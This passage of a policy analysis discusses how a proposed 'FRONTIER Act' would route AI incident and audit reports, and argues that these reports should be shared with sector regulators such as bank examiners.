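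Information might also fail to reach sector regulators. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who asked for them, and audit reports would go to those officials and the federal attorney general. The sponsors' summary mentions no duty to pass anything to the regulators of banks, hospitals or employers. A bank examiner might therefore approve a model for loan decisions without knowing that its developer had reported that outsiders had found a way to control it.

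Congress could close much of this gap without giving a central body authority over lending. It could require the Under Secretary to share relevant reports with sector regulators, and let those regulators request an investigation when the same fault appears in several firms. The Under Secretary would also need power to order a developer to correct a serious fault below the catastrophic threshold. Deciding which faults are serious would bring back part of the problem of having one body regulate varied uses, since a quirk that is harmless in a chatbot may be unlawful in a credit model. The sector regulator could make that judgement and the central office could deal with the developer, much as the road-safety agency and NASA divided the work in the Toyota case.
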